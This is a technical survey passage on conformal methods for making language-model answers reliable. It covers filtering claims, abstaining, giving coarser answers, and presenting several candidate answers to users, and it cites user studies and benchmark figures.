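The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average, and Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the error rate for one subject or user may differ greatly from the target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this on 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5, counting a biography as a failure if more than three false claims remained. With a single threshold for everyone, the failure rate varied with how often people visited the subject's Wikipedia page, and it was above the target for obscure people.

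### Adjusting the filter to the question

Cherian and colleagues replace the single threshold with one that depends on the question. They use quantile regression to estimate, from features of the question such as its topic, a threshold high enough for a share 1 − ε of similar questions. If the features are membership in groups fixed in advance, the guarantee holds within each group. For the biographies, this gave the promised failure rate whether the subject was famous or obscure. The filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, so answers about obscure people became more reliable but shorter. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) makes a similar change for sets of sampled answers.

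With a better score, the filter can keep more text, because a perfect score would lead it to delete only false claims. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores and weighted them to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with ε = 0.1, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so the filter still deleted most claims.

They therefore also let the guarantee level vary by question. The software predicts the level at which about 70% of the claims would be kept, filters the answer at that level, and reports it. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reported levels in the medical tests ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated.

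With this version, the user gets most of the answer and a calibrated probability, which may be more useful than a fragment with a 90% guarantee. But at 63%, more than one answer in three contains an unsupported claim, and the user doesn't know which. The medical labels are also imperfect, because GPT-3.5 judged the claims against reference answers, some of them written by language models. On the biographies, the scores were so weak that Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per text to keep the guarantee meaningful.

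### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many chatbots now look up documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). This makes false claims less common but doesn't guarantee any particular rate, so researchers have added conformal filters. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models documents sufficient to answer the question. The filters still left many answers empty when the factuality target was high, and an empty answer counts as right. Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many of those are right. They also check whether an answer that originally contained enough information still does after filtering.

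*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports such figures for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, in a system where the model decides whether to search again. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each of three collections. "Fully supported" in the table means that a verifier found every remaining claim supported.

| Questions | No filter: fully supported | 90% target: non-empty | Of these, fully supported | 95% target: non-empty | Of these, fully supported |
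|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.4% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 36.5% | 95.2% |
| Natural Questions | 65.3% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 17.2% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 85.3% | 74.4% | 89.4% | 51.2% | 95.6% |

At these rates, 1,000 questions from Natural Questions would produce 653 fully supported answers and 347 flawed ones without a filter. The 90% target would leave about 434 supported and 80 flawed answers. The 95% target would leave about 154 supported answers and fewer than 20 flawed ones, and 828 questions would go unanswered. Moving from 90% to 95% would remove about 60 flawed answers but also lose about 280 supported ones. That could make sense for questions about drug doses, but hardly for trivia questions.

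The small calibration set contributes to the loss at 95%. Each run used only 30 calibration answers, so the 95% threshold is the highest score that any unsupported claim in them received, and a single confident mistake determines how much every user loses.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports an earlier test, using GPT-4o mini and a fixed search procedure, in which a stricter filter barely helped. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of non-empty answers from 64.6% to 9.7%, but the share of those that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%. At the 95% target, 96.4% of answers succeeded by the official measure, because it counts empty answers as successes and about nine in ten were empty.

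The score may explain this. It multiplies each document's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product. This mainly measures whether the claim is on the right subject. A claim with the wrong date can resemble a document almost as closely as one with the right date. In both tests, the model that wrote the answers also judged whether the documents supported them, so the reported rates may be too favourable. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as much larger general models.

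Changing the model or the questions after calibration can also break the guarantee. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and filtered another model's answers, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the target rate, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. A developer would have to know in advance how often such false claims occur.

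### Steps that depend on one another

Most claims in a biography make sense by themselves, but a step in a calculation may be useless without the one before it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, give the example of a household that adds a new device and wants to know how much its electricity bill will rise. A small Llama model correctly calculated the old weekly consumption as 12 × 24 × 7 = 2,016, but later miscalculated 14 × 24 × 7 as 3,024 instead of 2,352. A filter applied to the finished solution deleted the correct first product because of its score, which removed the basis for the step that turned this product into a weekly bill.

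Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) handle this problem by keeping a step only if the filter also keeps every earlier step it depends on. The remaining steps form a coherent piece of reasoning, but dropping one doubtful step near the beginning can mean dropping almost everything after it. On one collection of questions, this method kept an average of 17% of the steps, and often none.

Wang and colleagues stop the model while it is still reasoning. After each new step, they compute an uncertainty score for the whole chain and include a small penalty for every step. For each calibration chain with a mistake, they record the score at the first false step. They set the stopping threshold so that only about a share ε of these chains would have reached that step. The proof requires the score to rise with every step, so the penalty must be large enough. Nobody can compute the size needed for all possible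 inputs, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the calibration chains.

With ε = 0.1, between 90% and 92% of the resulting chains contained no false step, but the chains kept only 25% to 35% of the original steps. A chain cut off this early usually won't reach the answer, so it is mainly useful as a starting point for further work. Wang and colleagues tested this with school mathematics problems and an 80% target. When the Llama model reworked its solutions after ordinary filtering, 70% of the right answers became wrong and 12% of the wrong ones became right. With early stopping, 16% of the right answers became wrong and 43% of the wrong ones became right.

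They also offer the opposite guarantee: at the chosen rate, the chain contains every true step. With ε = 0.1, these chains contained about 0.5 false steps on average. This guarantee suits someone who can check the reasoning and would rather find a mistake than lose a necessary step.

### Declining to answer

Deleting claims works only if the answer has several of them. If someone asks when a treaty was signed, the answer "1648" is a single claim, so the filter either keeps it or leaves nothing. Abstention methods treat every answer this way, either giving it whole or declining to answer.

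Yadkori and colleagues limit the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Their method uses conformal risk control, which chooses the most lenient confidence threshold for which (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) is at most ε. With n = 99 calibration questions and ε = 0.05, the threshold can allow at most four wrong answers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that this limit is less useful than a limit on errors among the answers the model gives. A system that answers only ten of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets the 5% limit, even though half of its answers are wrong.

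Xu and colleagues let the user choose what share of questions the model should answer, and then calculate how often those answers will be right. Suppose the model answers 600 of 999 calibration questions correctly, and the user wants it to answer half of all questions. The software sorts the questions by the model's uncertainty and sets the threshold at the 500th smallest value. Suppose 450 of the 600 right answers are at or below this threshold. The lower bound is

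(share of right answers kept × accuracy) / share of questions answered = (450/601 × 600/999) / 0.501 ≈ 0.90.

The model's accuracy would rise from 60% on all questions to about 90% on the half it answers. This is nearly the same as counting the right answers among the 500 below the threshold and finding 450.

The bound falls slightly short of a guarantee because its derivation uses the calibration accuracy, 600/999, as the model's true accuracy. The standard error of this estimate is about 1.5 percentage points with 999 questions and about 5 points with 100. The user also can't simply require 95% correctness, because the rate of correct answers depends on how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones.

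To improve the score, Xu and colleagues use measurements from inside the model. A language model builds an internal representation of the text layer by layer, and many researchers believe that parts of each layer, called MLP blocks, store most of its factual knowledge. Xu and colleagues measure how much these blocks contribute to the representation, how far they rotate it, and how closely the change follows the direction that representations tend to share. Rotation matters because it can change which word the model ranks highest, whereas changing only the representation's length can't. They treat an answer as more reliable if stored knowledge strongly shaped it.

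Across six collections of questions, an average of 75.0% of the answers given with this method were right, the highest among the methods compared. The method needs the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. A model that has firmly learned something false might also show the same signs of knowledge.

### A less exact answer

A chatbot that can't reliably give the year of a treaty may still be able to give the decade. The answer "the 1640s" stands for ten possible years and is right exactly when the true year is one of them. In 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and others applied this idea to classification with a tree of labels. According to Mohri and Hashimoto, that method can return a label from the middle of the tree to represent everything below it.

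Suppose a model gives 1648 a probability of 0.45, 1659 a probability of 0.20, 1645 a probability of 0.15, and 1643 and 1713 0.10 each. One simple rule starts from the most likely year and moves to broader labels until one has a total probability above a cut-off.

| Label | Total probability |
|---|---|
| 1648 | 0.45 |
| The 1640s | 0.70 |
| The 17th century | 0.90 |
| Any year | 1.00 |

With a cut-off of 0.60, the answer is "the 1640s", and with 0.85, it is "the 17th century". If the true year is 1659, the year and the decade are both wrong, so the cut-off has to be at least 0.70. For each calibration question, the software records the lowest cut-off that gives a correct answer, then sets the final cut-off to the value at the usual rank. If the model's probabilities are poor, the answers become vaguer.

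Fixed labels can force an answer to be vaguer than necessary. If a model can't decide between 1649 and 1650, the rule has to answer with the whole century, because the two years fall in different decades. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2025) allows a label to belong to several broader ones, so the labels could include periods that overlap the decades, such as 1645 to 1654. Its method can also return a short set of coarse labels, such as "the 1640s or the 1650s", instead of a single answer.

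### What the user receives

| Method | Output | What the guarantee or bound limits | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting claims | A shorter text, or none | Texts with a false claim, as a share of all questions | Details and context |
| Adjusting the level | Most of the text, with a probability | The gap between the stated probability and the true rate | A high level of certainty |
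| Stopping a chain of reasoning | The first steps | Chains with a false step, as a share of all questions | The conclusion |
| Abstention, Yadkori and colleagues | A full answer or none | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | The answers to hard questions |
| Abstention, Xu and colleagues | A full answer or none | Wrong answers, as a share of the answers given | The answers to hard questions |
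| Coarse labels | A less exact answer | Labels that exclude the truth, as a share of all questions | Precision |

The error rate among the answers given is the most relevant of these figures to someone who has received an answer. The other rates can look good because the system gave many people no answer. A developer who uses a filter can measure this rate separately, as Rehman and Yeh did, and publish it with the share of questions that got an answer.

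The best method depends on the question. Deleting claims suits a biography, which may still be useful with only half of its facts. Coarse labels suit dates, places and species, which have natural broader categories. Neither method helps much with a question such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. "Yes" is a single claim, and a broader answer that covered both "yes" and "no" would not be useful, so the system has to answer or decline.

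Even when a coarse answer is available, it can leave out information that a set would include. Applying the 18% cut-off from the first worked example to the treaty example would give the prediction set {1648, 1659}. The narrowest label in the table that includes both years is "the 17th century", which would leave a user with a hundred years to check instead of two.

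## How can several candidate answers be shown to someone who asked for one?

A prediction set can hold several candidates because the request was ambiguous or because the model can't reliably give the correct fact. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to book a table at Luigi's, and the town has two restaurants with that name. The set contains both, and the user can choose at once because they know which one they meant. Suppose someone else asks when a museum opened, and the set contains 1891, 1893 and 1901. This user doesn't know the date, so they can't tell from the list which year is right.

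The two users also differ in whether they can tell that the set lacks the right answer. If neither restaurant is the one the first user meant, they will notice and say so, which takes one more message. If the museum opened in 1887 and that date isn't among the three shown, the list looks as plausible as a correct one, and the second user has no reason to reject it.

Sometimes there are several candidate answers because the request is ambiguous, even though the facts are clear. If a museum opened in 1891 and moved to its present building in 1901, each date answers a different question. The user can choose between them once the chatbot explains the difference, but a set that contains only the dates doesn't include that explanation.

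### Five ways to show a set

| Display | What remains of the coverage guarantee | Work for the user booking a table | Work for the user asking for a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | All of it | Pick a restaurant | Check the dates elsewhere |
| Ranked list with probabilities | All of it for the list, none for the probabilities | Pick a restaurant, often the first | Decide whether the first date is likely enough |
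| One answer, others on request | All of it, but only for users who open the rest | Notice a wrong booking and change it | Suspect a mistake, open the list and check |
| One sentence naming every candidate | All of it, if the sentence omits none | Reply with a choice | Accept a less exact answer or check |
| Question back | All of it, if the question names every candidate and the user answers correctly | Answer the question | Usually none, because they can't answer |

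The plain list works well for the restaurants but saves the museum user little effort, because a reliable page about the museum would give the date anyway. The list is more useful to someone who half remembers the date and may recognise it. It is also enough for someone who only wants to know whether the museum is older than one that opened in 1920, since all three dates give the same answer.

Showing a probability beside each date helps the museum user decide whether to check further. If the list shows 1893 at 60%, 1891 at 25% and 1901 at 10%, a person writing a quiz might use 1893, while a person ordering a plaque would check first. But the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these probabilities, so they need a separate calibration check.

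The answer can list every candidate in one sentence, such as "The museum opened in 1891, 1893 or 1901." This sentence is true exactly when the set contains the real date, so the set's guarantee applies to it in full. Like back-off, this makes the answer less exact, but it still names the three candidate years. If a chatbot instead wrote "probably in 1893, though some sources give 1891", it would drop one candidate and add a claim about sources that the set doesn't support.

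If the chatbot shows only its top answer, the coverage guarantee no longer applies. A set with 90% coverage may have a top answer that is right 85% of the time or 40% of the time, and the user can't tell which. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that users consistently overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers, especially when they relied on the model's default explanations.

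### Reading several replies

Commercial chatbots typically give one reply at a time, according to *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025). The only exception they mention is Google's Bard, which could return three in 2023. Several experiments have examined how people read multiple replies, or a reply that contradicts itself. None used conformal sets, so they show how people handle disagreement but not what a coverage guarantee adds. Trials of conformal sets with human participants, such as the one by Cresswell and colleagues, used short labels. Quach and colleagues built sets of longer texts and evaluated them by set size and the number of samples taken.

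In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person guessed, then read one, two or three passages that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT and edited. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

People who read a single passage, or several that agreed, nearly always adopted the answer they read. Of the 57 who had first guessed differently, 54 switched, including 18 of the 19 who had guessed right and then read only passages with the wrong answer.

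When people read three passages, one of which disagreed with the other two, they became more stubborn but not more discerning. The table shows the results.

| First guess | Majority of the passages | Switched to the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 27 of 38 (71%) |
| Right | Wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The groups were small, but participants went against the majority about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. Several said they had simply counted the passages. With a list of raw samples, this habit could cancel much of the benefit of coverage, because users would choose a wrong answer that appears twice over a right one that appears once. Showing each distinct answer only once prevents this counting, but it also hides which answers came up more often.

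Lee and colleagues also tested participants' comprehension. After adjusting for the order of the passages and the share that were correct, people who read conflicting passages scored 0.13 standard deviations higher. The effect was significant with two passages but not with three, and the unadjusted averages with and without conflict were similar. Participants who read conflicting passages also rated the AI's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower. Some said the differences had forced them to stop and think.

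The order of the passages also mattered, as people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the main question when the first one was wrong. So the first candidate influences the reader even in a plain list, and a designer who doesn't want to rank the candidates still has to put them in some order.

The team recommends showing one reply when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. Above 90%, they think a second reply would add an unnecessary risk of learning something false. Their simulations don't clearly support that cut-off, because the estimated benefit of two replies for comprehension grew as accuracy rose. All their results come from one question, with replies of up to 180 words, and people might handle three bare dates better than three passages.

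### Agreement as a check

Swoopes and colleagues had 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, each work on one question with three displays: one GPT-4 reply, ten replies, and ten replies with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. The questions included who invented the lightbulb and how a senior engineer could keep a healthy work-life balance. Questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed showed no significant differences between the displays. With so few participants, the study could have missed small or moderate effects. Participants also saw the same question each time, so what they learned from one display could have influenced their ratings of the next.

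In interviews, several people said they had used agreement among the replies as a check. One said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." When the replies disagreed, one participant thought the model had no idea what it was talking about. Another thought the varied replies about the lightbulb showed how much the model knew, whether or not all the facts were true. People who had asked for advice were more willing to accept differing replies, which makes sense because several pieces of advice can be good at once.

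A logic puzzle from the study shows that the most common answer can be wrong. Keira has a brother and is the eldest child at home. Clarissa also has a brother but is the youngest child, and Olive, another youngest child, has a sister. The question is who has an elder brother, and only Clarissa can have one. Of the ten GPT-4 replies that the paper prints, eight begin by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. A reader who followed the majority would get it wrong, but a list of both names would include the right one. The puzzle is an unusual factual question because the user has all the information needed to check the candidates, which most people who ask for a museum's opening date don't have.

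### One answer with the rest out of sight

Many designers would probably prefer to show one answer and put the others behind a button, which keeps the conversation simple. Whether this helps depends on how often people press the button. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured something similar in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where they offered people links to sources.

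The study's 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of an invented chatbot called Theta, which gave one reply per question. Half the replies were wrong, half had an explanation, and half had links. Participants clicked at least one link in only 26% of the cases where links were available, and 189 of them never clicked any. People who clicked were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those who didn't, although this may be because more careful people click more.

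Suppose a chatbot's top answer is right 70% of the time and its prediction sets have 90% coverage. If users open the hidden candidates 26% of the time, at the same rate whether the top answer is right or wrong, they see the right answer about 75% of the time (0.70 + 0.26 × 0.20). They therefore get only about 5 of the 20 percentage points of extra coverage. The chatbot could open the list automatically when the set has more than one member, but then it would be showing an ordinary list.

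The links helped people judge replies. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What the reply contained | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Links made people more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. For the museum, this suggests putting a source beside each date instead of a paragraph arguing for it. The user could then compare the sources, which is more useful than comparing three confident explanations. However, the experiment tested only single replies, and its links mostly led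 to accurate pages.

Contradictions inside a reply also made people more cautious. For example, one wrong reply said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong replies that contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found a similar pattern with a chatbot of the same name. People gave the same answer as the chatbot 75.5% of the time overall, but 62.3% when its reply was inconsistent.

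Only three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so differences between the questions could explain part of the effect. None of the right explanations contained one, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also discourage people from accepting right answers.

In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT freely, so they could see it change its answer from one reply to the next. When its first reply was wrong, they ended up with the same wrong answer in nine of 13 cases. One participant noticed that the date of Tesla's first car had changed from 2008 to 2006, asked about it in three more rounds and got the question right. A display that gave both dates from the start would have shown everyone the disagreement that this participant saw by chance.

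### Asking which request the user meant

When a user's request is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask a question, as KnowNo does with its menu of actions. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for customer-service chatbots, which sort each message into one of a fixed list of requests. If the prediction set contains one request, the chatbot proceeds with it. If it contains two to seven, a language model turns them into a question. If it contains more than seven, the chatbot asks the customer to rephrase or passes them to a human.

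The results depend heavily on the messages. The table shows four of the seven collections. The last one has real messages in Dutch from the banking industry.

| Collection (number of possible requests) | Target | Coverage | One-member sets | Options per question | Too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C150 (150) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.66 | 0% |
| ACID (175) | 98% | 98% | 87% | 3.01 | 3% |
| B77 (77) | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.84 | 4% |
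| Dutch bank (61) | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.46 | 11% |

On the Dutch messages, the chatbot would ask roughly two in three customers to choose between options, even at the lowest of the four targets. Always offering the five most likely requests gave the same coverage there, but every customer would have to read five options.

The coverage figures leave out the messages the system rejected as too ambiguous, while the conformal guarantee applies to all messages together. Den Hengst and colleagues also chose the error level by looking at the calibration data, which the standard proof doesn't allow, though coverage on the test messages still met the target. The questions the language model wrote could leave out an option, as KnowNo's could, and the researchers didn't check them thoroughly.

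Some customers want something that isn't on the chatbot's list, so no set can contain it. The researchers tested whether a large set is a sign of such a request, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With the usual settings, the system scored only 0.07 on C150. Settings tuned for this purpose raised the score to 0.91, but in ordinary conversations they would produce many more questions, with more options in each. It is simpler to add "none of these" to every question, as KnowNo does with its fifth option.

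No customers took part in the tests. The limit of seven options comes from general research on human memory, and den Hengst and colleagues say the effect of longer questions on satisfaction still needs study. A customer can probably choose easily among three short options such as "block my card", "replace my card" and "report a payment", and needs no outside information to do so.

### Choosing the question that narrows the set most

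A chatbot can also ask about something other than the candidates. A patient usually can't say which of four diseases they have, but they can say whether they have a fever. So when the chatbot is unsure about a fact, asking the user a question can sometimes help, provided the user knows something relevant.

*Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses the size of prediction sets to choose its next question. For each possible question, the software estimates the average size of the set after the answer. It asks the question with the smallest estimate, adds the answer to the conversation and repeats until further questions seem to make little difference.

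Suppose four animals are equally likely and the true one always stays in the set. If two of them live in water, asking whether the animal lives in water leaves two candidates whatever the answer. If only one has stripes, asking about stripes leaves one candidate a quarter of the time and three otherwise. That averages 2.5 candidates, so the software would ask about water.

The usual way to choose questions is to minimise entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Computing it directly requires accurate probabilities, which language models often don't provide. Chan and colleagues rely on an upper limit that uses set size instead:

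H(Y | X) < λ + (1 − ε + 1/(n+1)) × log(average set size).

H(Y | X) is the entropy of the right answer Y given the conversation X, n is the number of calibration cases, and λ depends on ε, n and the number of possible answers. A smaller average set size lowers the upper limit on this entropy, but not necessarily the entropy itself. With 20 possible answers, ε = 0.1 and 100 calibration cases, λ is about 0.72. Even if every set had only one member, the limit would still allow slightly more entropy than the 0.69 of a fair coin toss, measured on the same scale.

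The method was tested on a guessing game with 20 animals, in which one language model asked the questions and another answered them. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, when it wrote its own questions. Uncertainty of Thought is a rival method that looks several questions ahead and works only with yes-or-no answers.

| Method | Type of answer | Average number of questions | Right guesses |
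|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of Thought | Yes or no | 13.6 | 57% |
| Direct entropy estimate | Yes or no | 11.4 | 31% |
| Set size | Yes or no | 11.9 | 37% |
| Direct entropy estimate | Sentences | 10.0 | 65% |
| Set size | Sentences | 10.6 | 83% |

Set size did better than the direct estimate with both types of answer, but the 65% figure varied by 18 percentage points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. With yes-or-no answers, the rival method was clearly better. The jump from 37% to 83% came from letting the answering model reply in sentences, which carry more information. All the yes-or-no results are poor for this game, since five well-chosen yes-or-no questions can tell 20 animals apart.

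The method doesn't guarantee that the final answer is right at a chosen rate. Chan and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each length of conversation, using questions picked at random or suggested by a language model. In use, the software picks the questions that shrink the set most, so the conversations differ from those used for calibration. In the tests with a fixed list of questions, coverage was close to the target when it was 99% but fell short when it was 95%. The researchers leave a guarantee for the whole conversation to future work.

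They also tried the method on MediQ, a set of medical exam questions with four possible answers each. One model played the doctor and another, which had the patient's record, played the patient. Choosing questions by set size gave more accurate answers than the direct estimate in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about the same accuracy in neurology. Coverage fell below the target in neurology, which the team attributes to having only 36 calibration cases. With so few cases, coverage varies with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points at the 70% target used there, but it isn't lower on average.

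The simulated patients were unusually well informed. The software built its questions from the facts in each record, so every question had an answer. In one published example, the doctor model generates a question about the patient's blood level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron, and the patient model outputs the exact figure. A real patient would need a recent blood test to answer that. The person asking about the museum has even less information. They may know which town it is in, but probably nothing that would help the chatbot choose between 1891, 1893 and 1901.
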